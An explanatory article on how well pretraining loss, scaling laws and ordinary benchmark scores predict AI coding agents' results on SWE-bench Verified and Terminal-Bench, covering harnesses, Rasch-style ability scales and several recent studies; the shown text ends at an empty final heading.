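# How well model metrics and scaling fits predict the performance of AI agents

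## Models, harnesses and how agents are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results before it chooses the next one. The model, meaning the trained network, only takes in text and puts out text. A separate program called the harness, or scaffold in many papers, gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and ends the run. Each agent is one model running in one harness, so a score on an agent benchmark measures the two together.

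Forecasters who want to predict what agents will be able to do mostly have data on the model alone: its release date, its scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests, and often an estimate of how much computation went into training it. Sometimes they also have its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it has not seen. AI companies have a practical reason to want such predictions too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a coding benchmark as one of the tests the company uses to track and forecast how well its models act autonomously, under its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The same announcement reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task version of the benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one, so a forecast based only on the model could have been wrong by a factor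 of ten.

People in the field use terms loosely enough that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify them. "Harness" causes real confusion because people also use it for the software that hands out benchmark tasks and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness". It is clearer still to call the grading software the evaluation program and keep "harness" for the software that runs the model.

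### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's benchmark belongs to the SWE-bench family, whose tasks come from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one report, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, said that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code read a variable before giving it a value. The report is a few lines long and includes the failing call and the error message.

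Suppose an agent gets this task in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python from the team behind SWE-bench. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, lay out the same design step by step. (The loop is theirs; the particular commands here are only plausible ones.)

The harness starts by opening an isolated copy of SymPy as the code stood before the fix, then pastes the bug report into a prepared set of instructions. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, includes a shortened version of such instructions for mini-SWE-agent. Under them, the model has to find the relevant files, reproduce the problem where possible, change only source code, check the result and leave a clean set of edits.

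The model then returns text containing some reasoning and one shell command, perhaps a search for the line that defines `kernS`. The harness extracts the command, runs it with a time limit (30 seconds in the tutorial), and appends the output to a list of messages. It then sends the whole list back to the model, which keeps no memory between calls. On the next turns the model might print the function, run the failing expression, get the same error as the user, edit the file and run the expression again.

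If the model's text contains no command, or two, the harness replies with a fixed reminder of the format. If the model opens an interactive editor that waits for a keypress, the time limit expires and the harness adds the error message to the history, where the model can react to it. Lieret and colleagues note that weaker models break the format more often, so this error handling helps some models more than others.

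The loop ends when the model issues a finishing command. GitHub says its Copilot coding tool works the same way, with the program running whatever the model requests and the model determining when to stop. Harnesses can also cut a run short. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, set a budget of $4 per task, and when a run exceeded it, their harness submitted whatever edits existed.

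The evaluation program grades the agent's edits, called a patch, by applying them to a copy of the code and running two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. For `kernS`, the test calls the function on the reported expression and checks the answer. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The agent never sees these tests. A patch that fails any of them scores the same as no patch.

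The model contributes every command, every line of code and usually the decision to finish. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the harness determines: what goes into the model's context, how tool calls work, how the model's output is parsed, when to retry, how to summarise a long history and when to stop. Mini-SWE-agent handles most of these in the simplest way. SWE-agent, its 2024 predecessor, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects edits with syntax errors, and it shrinks all but the last five command outputs to one line each. Ten steps into a task, the same model's context would contain quite different text in the two harnesses.

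Real runs are more complicated than the `kernS` sketch. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares the logs of three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, each named after its harness. One task was to fix a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, which was ignoring its users' lists of files to skip. OpenHands fixed it. SWE-agent reasoned correctly about the cause, but its first edit made Pylint skip every file, and it never recovered. Prometheus also found the cause, but it hit a limit while still gathering context and delivered no patch. The benchmark records both of these runs simply as failures. The harness set the limit, but the three agents also ran different models, so we can't tell from this case whether Prometheus would have succeeded with a looser one.

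### The two benchmarks and their scores

The resolve rate is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. With one attempt per task, the two are equal, and Yang and colleagues use the names interchangeably. With several attempts per task, pass@1 is the average over all of them rather than the best result. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a pass@3 of 98% on that task, but only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

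In pass@1, "one attempt" means one attempt by the agent. Some harnesses have the model try a task several times and then pick one patch to submit, and the public leaderboard lists these systems alongside simple loops. Their pass@1 is accurate for the agent but overstates how often the model solves a task in a single try.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, drawn from the 2,294 that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 Python projects in *SWE-bench*. The best model they tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original set, working without a loop from files that a search program had picked. Many tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests required details that weren't mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and discarded any task that at least one of the three considered seriously flawed.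 This removed 68.3% of them, and the 500 tasks came from the rest. Most are small. The developers estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

SWE-bench Verified is less useful than it was. The top score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark. Those flaws ought to cap scores near 84%, but models have seen some of the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*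 page labels it flawed. Researchers still use it because its maintainers publish every agent's result on every task. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found 166 usable runs submitted between October 2023 and September 2026, with 83,000 individual results. A two-point gap between top agents means little, but the full set of results still separates weak agents from strong ones.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is smaller, with 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a command-line terminal, such as compiling software, training a model or breaking a cipher. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, an isolated environment, tests and a reference solution that proves the task possible. Leaderboard submissions all run through one evaluation program, Harbor, and are supposed to include five attempts per task, but submitters choose their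 own harness. The five attempts reduce the effect of luck within a task but don't make up for the small number of tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample and allow one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 89 tasks and about 2 on 500.

Both benchmarks have a reference harness, a fixed and fairly simple harness for comparing many models. Terminal-Bench's is Terminus 2. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks (58.3%) in an unmodified Terminus 2. The maintainers of SWE-bench Verified use mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how the model issues commands.

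### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentages are awkward to forecast with. They stop at 100, and they depend on which tasks the benchmark's builders happened to include. Researchers therefore often convert them with a formula that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch devised for school and intelligence tests. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, on the same scale, and relates them to the probability *p* that the agent solves the task:

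ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability − difficulty

The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. The unit of the scale is the logit. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero, the odds are even and *p* is 50%. When ability is one logit above difficulty, the odds are *e* to the power of 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and *p* is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. At two logits above, *p* is 88%, at three above it is 95%, and at one below it is 27%.

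The same gain in ability raises an agent's probability of success more on some tasks than on others. One extra logit adds 23 percentage points on a task where the agent had a 50% chance, but only 7 on a task where it had an 88% chance. The agent's expected resolve rate is the average of these probabilities over all the tasks, so it rises fastest when many tasks are close to the agent's own level.

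A fitting program estimates each agent's ability and each task's difficulty from a table of which agents solved which tasks. It chooses the values that make those results most probable. Only the differences between these values affect the probabilities, so the zero point is set by convention. A task is "difficult" only in the sense that few agents solved it.

The formula assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard, which is not quite true. Of the three agents that Majgaonkar and colleagues compared on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent alone solved 71 tasks, OpenHands alone solved 17 and Prometheus alone solved 8. The formula counts a weaker agent's unique successes as luck, though some of them probably reflect a real speciality. Bulut tried a richer version in which tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. It fitted the data better, but its ability estimates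 correlated .995 with those from the simple version, so the simple version is almost as good for ranking agents. The richer version still places all agents on a single scale, so it cannot capture specialities either.

Most statistical work on agents builds on this form. A time horizon is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks to estimate a single ability for each model. A variance split treats an agent's ability as the sum of a part from the model, a part from the harness and a remainder specific to the pair, and estimates how much each part varies.

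### Forecasting and attribution

People who ask whether the model or the harness matters more are often asking two questions at once, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to the other. The forecasting question is whether measurements on models predict agent scores from one generation to the next. The attribution question is how much of the spread in scores among agents that exist at the same time is due to the model.

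In a hypothetical example, this year's models differ from their average by 0.1 logits either way, and the choice of harness changes any model's ability by 0.5 logits either way. Harnesses then account for 96% of the variance in ability. If last year's models are added, two logits weaker and running in the same harnesses, the model accounts for 80% of the variance, even though no harness has changed. A forecaster who knew only each model's year could have predicted most of the differences in ability.

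Real scores roughly follow this pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's own. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit the claim to long tasks and to models of comparable strength. Across model generations, the model matters more. In August 2024, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the best openly available harness that OpenAI tried. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page reports 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much later model, in a harness with no tool except the shell. A more elaborate harness can't explain that difference, though leaked answers may explain part of it.

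It is therefore worth checking the time window behind any share attributed to the model. Bulut's SWE-bench runs span almost three years, so a share computed from all of them mixes progress between model generations with differences among competing models.

The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction. The model could account for nearly all of the spread among agents even if no known metric predicted which model would do well, because attribution requires only the models' names and not a number measured beforehand. Pretraining loss is an obvious candidate for a metric that fails in this way, since developers can measure it before post-training, the later stage of examples and reinforcement learning that shapes how a model acts.

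## From pretraining loss to task scores

Pretraining loss attracts forecasters because developers can predict it well before they train a model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss on a text is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as training grows, and Hoffmann and colleagues refined the curve in 2022:

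loss = *L*∞ + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (roughly six per parameter per token of training text). *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Developers find *a* and *b* by training a series of small models. Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents imply a *b* of about 0.15 when model size and data grow in balance, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above *L*∞.

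Nobody wants a low loss for its own sake, so a forecaster needs a second curve that turns loss into a task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the usual form, which in slightly different letters is

score = *k* · exp(*c* · loss) + *s*

where *k*, *c* and *s* are constants for the task. If the formula holds, a plot of the score against exp(*c* · loss) is a straight line, and the forecaster can extend it. Earlier researchers tried to go directly from compute or model size to the score, but the relationship was often noisy. Loss works better because two models that reach the same loss with different sizes and amounts of data tend to get similar scores.

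Errors in the first curve carry over into the second. In an invented example, a developer can predict a planned model's loss to within 0.01, and the task score rises by 3 points for every 0.01 that the loss falls. The loss error alone makes the score uncertain by 3 points. If scores also scatter by 4 points around the second curve, and the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. A wrong slope can cause a larger error because its effect grows as the planned model's loss gets further from the losses used in the fit. If the planned model's loss is 0.1 below the lowest of those, the score rises by 30 points over that gap, and a fitted slope that is 20% too steep makes the forecast 6 points too high. If the second curve has the wrong shape altogether, error bars computed from the small models will not show it.

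The best-known early success skipped the middle step. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the forecast was very accurate for the group it showed and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method is poorly suited to the very hard problems that agent benchmarks largely consist of, because small models almost never solve them and so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

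### How often the second curve holds

Lourie and colleagues checked the second curve on existing results, mainly from Gadre and colleagues, who trained models on several text collections in 2024 and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, Lourie and colleagues exponentiated the loss and checked whether the scores then lay close to a straight line. They sorted the tasks that failed into five groups: those whose scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or stayed flat and then jumped.

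Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) passed. The failures included well-known tests, so the result isn't due to an odd choice of tasks. But the result is for individual tasks, while Gadre and colleagues claimed that the average error over many tasks is predictable. Both can be true, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average. A resolve rate on 500 coding tasks is also an average, which should make it somewhat easier to predict, but similar tasks are likely to have similar irregularities, and these would cancel less.

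Small changes in set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, altered the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. For each task, they kept the models and task scores the same and changed only the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, both groups of models followed the same line when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between two validation texts reversed which group was ahead.

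They also compared results on ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a 2025 study, using loss on C4 text for both. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends between the studies. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in the later study but rose and fell in the earlier one, which had offered fewer answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the later study, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. So some failures reflect a weak experiment rather than a task whose scores are unrelated to loss. A forecaster still has to verify the curve for each task and set-up, and can't reuse one from a paper that used a different validation text.

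### Loss and reinforcement learning

All of this concerns models that have only been pretrained. Agents run on models that have also been post-trained, often with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In the most careful experiment so far, the link between pretraining loss and task scores was tighter after this further training, although one might reasonably expect it to be weaker.

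In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so that they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on the moves of human games, then taught them to write out candidate lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, starting from many different points in pretraining. A puzzle resembles a very short agent task. The model makes a move, the environment responds, and a single wrong move fails the whole puzzle.

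They summarised the results in one formula:

score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g* · (log₁₀ *C*RL − 20)

*C*RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function *f* gives the score at a reference level of 10²⁰ operations, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in *C*RL, which depends on model size and especially on the number of pretraining tokens. The researchers measured how well loss predicts the score with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Its absolute value was 0.93 at a reference level of 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted scores less closely before reinforcement learning than at high levels of it.

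One plausible explanation for the tightening is that reinforcement learning makes scores depend less on chance differences in how models rank moves. Before reinforcement learning, a model may rank the right move just behind a wrong one. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured, which would remove some of this chance variation and leave the differences that came from pretraining. On hard puzzles, though, it also strengthened wrong moves.

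The other explanation is that the gaps between models' scores grow because of how the scores are calculated. Each score at a reference level is a point on a straight line fitted to one training run, so moving the reference from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ adds four times that run's slope. Models with more pretraining tend to have steeper slopes, so the lines spread apart and random scatter changes fewer ranks. Some of the scores at 10²⁰ are also extrapolated. By the paper's compute formula, even the longest run of the 20-million-parameter model would use less than 10¹⁹ operations if every answer were the maximum length. The 0.99 therefore describes the fitted lines more than measured scores, and the 0.93 is the safer figure.

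Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with language. They took 14 checkpoints, or saved stages, of one 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text, and gave each the same post-training. Checkpoints with lower loss ended up with higher scores, and more predictably so at higher levels of reinforcement learning.

The result is good evidence that pretraining loss can still predict performance after post-training when everything else stays fixed. The models in the chess experiment shared an 81-token vocabulary, a source of games, a post-training recipe and a puzzle format. Models from competing companies share almost none of these things. Shen and colleagues also used the measured pretraining loss when they tested the formula on held-out runs, so the test didn't include any error from predicting the loss.

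### Predicting tool use within one training run

A developer can hold most of them fixed within a single training run. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *MobileLLM-R2*, while training a 2.5-billion-parameter model small enough for a phone. They wanted to know when more pretraining would stop improving the finished agent. Instead of loss, they used 20 zero-shot scores, from ordinary tests with no worked examples in the prompt, covering six areas such as mathematics, science and code. They also measured sampling lift, the model's success rate with 16 tries minus its rate with one. A large lift suggests that the model can find solutions that it doesn't yet produce reliably but might after post-training.

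In one study, researchers took a checkpoint every 50,000 training steps, post-trained it with a fixed recipe and measured its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. Using checkpoints from before step 500,000, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to limit overfitting, to predict the BFCL score from zero-shot test scores. Its forecasts tracked the measured scores on later checkpoints, which were not used in the fit. The formula could reflect a stall in the post-trained score even when the average zero-shot score kept rising. The four code tests carried 37.7% of the total weight in the formula.

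That weight is less informative than it looks, because many different sets of weights would have fitted about equally well. The formula had 21 inputs, and with one checkpoint per 50,000 steps, at most ten checkpoints came before step 500,000. Ridge regression favors small weights, which is why it produced this set. The later checkpoints also came from the same run as the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues' formula is useful for deciding when to stop a run, but nothing suggests that its weights would work for another company's model.

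BFCL scores are also a poor guide to performance on long agent tasks. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small NVIDIA model, scored 53.8% on BFCL, compared with 50.6% for MobileLLM-R2, but it resolved only 7.3% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.9% for MobileLLM-R2. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much post-training can change results when pretraining stays the same. The model resolved none of SWE-bench Verified after post-training only on long reasoning problems, 25.4% after post-training only on multi-step agent data, and 27.0% after post-training on both. All three versions started from the same base model (the model before post-training), so no measurement of that base model could have distinguished their results.

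### Scaling the data for agent training

If post-training matters that much, a forecaster would like a scaling curve for it too. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, fitted one for each of three kinds of data. Environments are the settings in which the model practises, each with its own tools and rules. Tasks are the things it has to do there, and trajectories are its repeated attempts at the same task in the same environment. They defined a loss as the negative logarithm of the agent's success rate on test tasks and fitted

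loss = *L*∞ + *K* · *D*^(−α)

with *D* as the amount of one kind of data and the other two fixed. A larger α means that more of that data helps more.

For an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, tested on SWE-bench Verified, α was 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for trajectories. Doubling the number of environments would remove about 24% of the reducible loss, compared with 15% for tasks and 7% for trajectories. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain tested, although the values varied, and He et al. make a claim only about the order. Most of the benefit of environments seems to come from variety in the underlying material. Drawing 64 environments from eight code repositories instead of one raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

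Fits from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters predicted that a model of 14 billion would solve 51.7% of test problems with four times the largest compute budget in the fit. It solved 51.3%. This is impressive, but the problems were in mathematics, with a Python interpreter as the tool, and the forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of only four, compared with a thousand in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast.

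He and colleagues compared two runs with the same model, compute and number of training tokens. Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points because the data was divided differently among environments, tasks and trajectories. This may be the more important result for someone who has only public information, since they couldn't have predicted which run would do better from the amount of compute a company used for reinforcement learning.

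### Does loss predict SWE-bench scores?

The ideal test would measure the ordinary pretraining loss of many base models on the same text, give them all the same post-training, and compare their SWE-bench resolve rates in one harness. No such test seems to exist for leading models.

One reason is that leading companies have mostly kept their models' size and training compute secret since the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which plotted the model's loss on OpenAI's internal codebase but omitted both figures. Outsiders can estimate compute, but they can't measure the loss of a base model they can't run.

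Published losses would also be hard to compare, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 120-byte sentence, for a total loss of 60 bits each. If one splits the sentence into 30 tokens and the other into 24, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 bits per token. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this, giving 0.5 bits per byte for both.

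Companies train on different texts, so their reported losses measure how well models predict different material. Lourie and colleagues found that even when models are compared on a common text, the choice of that text can reverse the result. Some developers now also include agent data in pretraining. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen base model on about 300 billion further tokens, largely synthetic agent data, before any post-training. A loss measured on general web text could easily fail to reflect what such a stage adds.

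Developers have responded by measuring loss on text that more closely resembles the agent's work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, compares three versions of one Qwen model that had received small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining on code. Each version then went through the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on agentic coding tasks. Versions with lower loss after fine-tuning earned more reward. The design is close to ideal, but a steady trend across only three versions is weak evidence. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line agents, describes tracking bits per byte on recorded agent runs during training.

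Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Before They Can Solve*. They recorded successful runs by much stronger models in mini-SWE-agent, then replayed each one, running the task's tests after every change to the code to find the decisive step, the first edit after which the tests passed. In the `kernS` task, this would be the edit that made the failing call return the right answer. They then gave ten openly available base models everything before that step and measured, in bits per byte, how well each predicted the edit.

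The resulting ranking closely matched the finished models' resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, which ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%, with a Spearman correlation of 0.964. The correlation was 0.915 when Yu and colleagues averaged the loss over every step instead of using only the decisive one. For the same base models' HumanEval scores, it was −0.394. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's HumanEval performance well, but HumanEval scores did not help rank these models as future agents.

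With only ten models, the correlations have wide margins of error. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.85 to 0.99 for the decisive step and 0.66 to 0.98 for all steps, so the decisive step's advantage could be luck. The HumanEval interval, about −0.8 to 0.3, includes zero. *APTBench* (2025), which tests base models with multiple-choice questions built from agent runs, gives another reason for caution. Yu and colleagues judged 43.2% of its software questions invalid, but its average software score still correlated at 0.879 with the finished models' results. If a test with that many invalid questions can rank these ten models well, a high correlation isn't strong evidence that a measure captures the right thing.

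A single loss figure per model also gives only one ranking, so it can't fully match two benchmarks that rank the models differently. Kimi K2 came fourth of the ten models on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the correlation between the decisive-step loss and Terminal-Bench scores was lower, at 0.833.

Base models can also be run directly as agents, without using loss. Yu and colleagues ran six this way, and five resolved nothing, mainly because base models have not learned to operate a harness. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* by adapting the harness to the model. They presented the task as a log for the model to continue, included the first few steps of another model's run, and gave one hint if the model repeated itself or submitted without editing anything. Six base models resolved between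 7.1% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified in this adapted version of SWE-agent.

Qin and colleagues also tracked one of their own models through pretraining. Its resolve rate rose from 10.15% to 27.30% during a single stage, the first to include agent-like data and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Because both changes came at once, their separate effects are unknown. Still, a forecast based only on compute and general loss can't easily account for such a large jump from a change in the kind of data.

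Even a perfect ranking of base models would not predict their resolve rates. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of their ten base models on identical data and tested them in one harness. The three ranked in the same order as they did by decisive-step loss and in the public results. However, their resolve rates were 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, while the companies' own finished versions had reached 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. Because the base models were the same, the gaps of 7 to 10 points came from differences in post-training and test conditions.

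## Predicting agent scores from other benchmark scores

Outsiders cannot measure a closed model's pretraining loss, but they can usually look up its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used such scores to predict how well models would do as agents. They called their formula an observational scaling law because they fitted it to existing public models instead of training their own.

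### How the method works

The method starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per test. Ruan and colleagues compiled one for 77 base models from 21 families. A family is one developer's set of similar models in different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The eight tests included MMLU (school and university subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (the Python exercises from OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast).

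They then reduced each row to three numbers by principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of the model's test scores *B*₁ to *B*₈:

*S*ₖ = *w*ₖ₁ · *B*₁ + *w*ₖ₂ · *B*₂ + … + *w*ₖ₈ · *B*₈

The first component weights the tests so that the models' combined scores spread out as far as possible. The second does the same for the differences that remain, and so on. The first component was in effect a weighted average of all eight tests and explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores. The first three together explained about 97%.

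Within each family, the components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

*S*ₖ ≈ θₖ · log *C* + νₖ

For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variance within a family. The constants θₖ and νₖ differ between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute, so a single curve from compute to scores fits a mixed group of models badly. If a model's compute is secret, a forecaster can skip the fit to compute, since the components come from test scores alone.

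The last step links the components to *p*, the target score as a fraction:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α

Ruan and colleagues also fitted a small correction for the lowest score a model can get. Otherwise, the formula is the same as Rasch's, with the weighted sum as the model's ability and −α as the benchmark's difficulty. The forecaster fits the constants to data from weaker models, then inserts a stronger model's components to predict its score.

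### The agent test

Ruan and colleagues tried to predict models' overall scores on AgentBench and average success rates on AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks, from their scores on seven ordinary tests. They used 27 models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, though not all 27 had scores on both agent benchmarks. They held out the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the formula to the rest.

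They judged the forecasts accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points higher than the models used in the fit. They plotted the errors but did not tabulate them. When they held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

The first component contributed most to the spread in forecasts. The third had a slightly larger coefficient on AgentBench, but models differ much less along it. When the component coefficients are converted into weights on the original tests, HumanEval has the largest weight for both benchmarks, at 2.63 for AgentBench and 3.36 for AgentBoard. With the AgentBench weight, a 40-point increase in a model's HumanEval score, with its other scores unchanged, would raise a forecast of 20% to about 41%.

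The other weights were less stable. MMLU had the second-largest weight on AgentBench (2.34) but a weight of −0.10 on AgentBoard. GSM8K had the second-largest weight on AgentBoard (2.28) but a weight of −0.42 on AgentBench. As with Zhao and colleagues' formula, quite different weights would probably have fitted about as well, so the weights are weak evidence of which skills agents need.

This early result was promising, but it rests on three held-out scores from models that are now far out of date. In September 2024, Ruan and colleagues tested their previously published formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas did reasonably well, but none of these tests used an agent benchmark.

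### The same idea on current models

The largest later test comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 26 of which test agents or tool use. Less than a quarter of the table has an entry. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds, rescales each benchmark and predicts a missing entry as

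overall mean + model's offset + benchmark's offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

Each *u* is the model's position on an unobserved factor, and the matching *v* is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one, three or more.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, their method, BenchPress, predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Guessing the benchmark's average gave an error of about 10. On the same table, Ruan and colleagues' older method had an error of 5.9 points with the eight most widely reported benchmarks as inputs, and 12.2 when Zeng and Papailiopoulos first filled every gap in the table with estimates. The comparison favours BenchPress, which they designed for tables with many gaps. They say the older method is better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

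A harder test predicted each model's scores using only models released before it. Across 27 models, the median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on the unrevealed scores because the calculation counts every revealed score as a perfect prediction. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores, so with ten revealed, its median error is the smallest of the 11 real errors.

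BenchPress has further limits for forecasting agents. The 4.6 points is a median over every kind of benchmark, most of which involve no agent. The scores also come from many different set-ups, so BenchPress predicts roughly what a company would publish, which may differ from what its model would score in a given harness. Its 90% intervals are typically 27 points wide, so a forecast of 60% means about 46% to 74%.

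### Why different tests agree

These methods work because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI measured this for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks from the same category put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, and two from different categories do so about 75% of the time. Epoch AI built its capability index because of this agreement.

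In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which includes benchmarks of economically useful work, the first component explains 79.4% of the variance, almost the same share as in 2024. Two benchmarks can still be almost uncorrelated when the first component is large. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, yet HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

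The meaning of the first component is less clear. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns also found that the components generalized less well to new tests than those from his own statistical model, which treats size separately. If size also drives agent performance, such a proxy is still useful for forecasting, but it can't do much to distinguish two models of similar size.

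A second component might capture agent skill in particular. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one, only borderline significant, that looked like "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' table, the second factor instead groups agentic search with competition mathematics, opposite coding and long documents. Neither is a safe basis for a forecast, because the two analyses differ on whether agent skill goes with mathematical skill.

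### Models released in the same month

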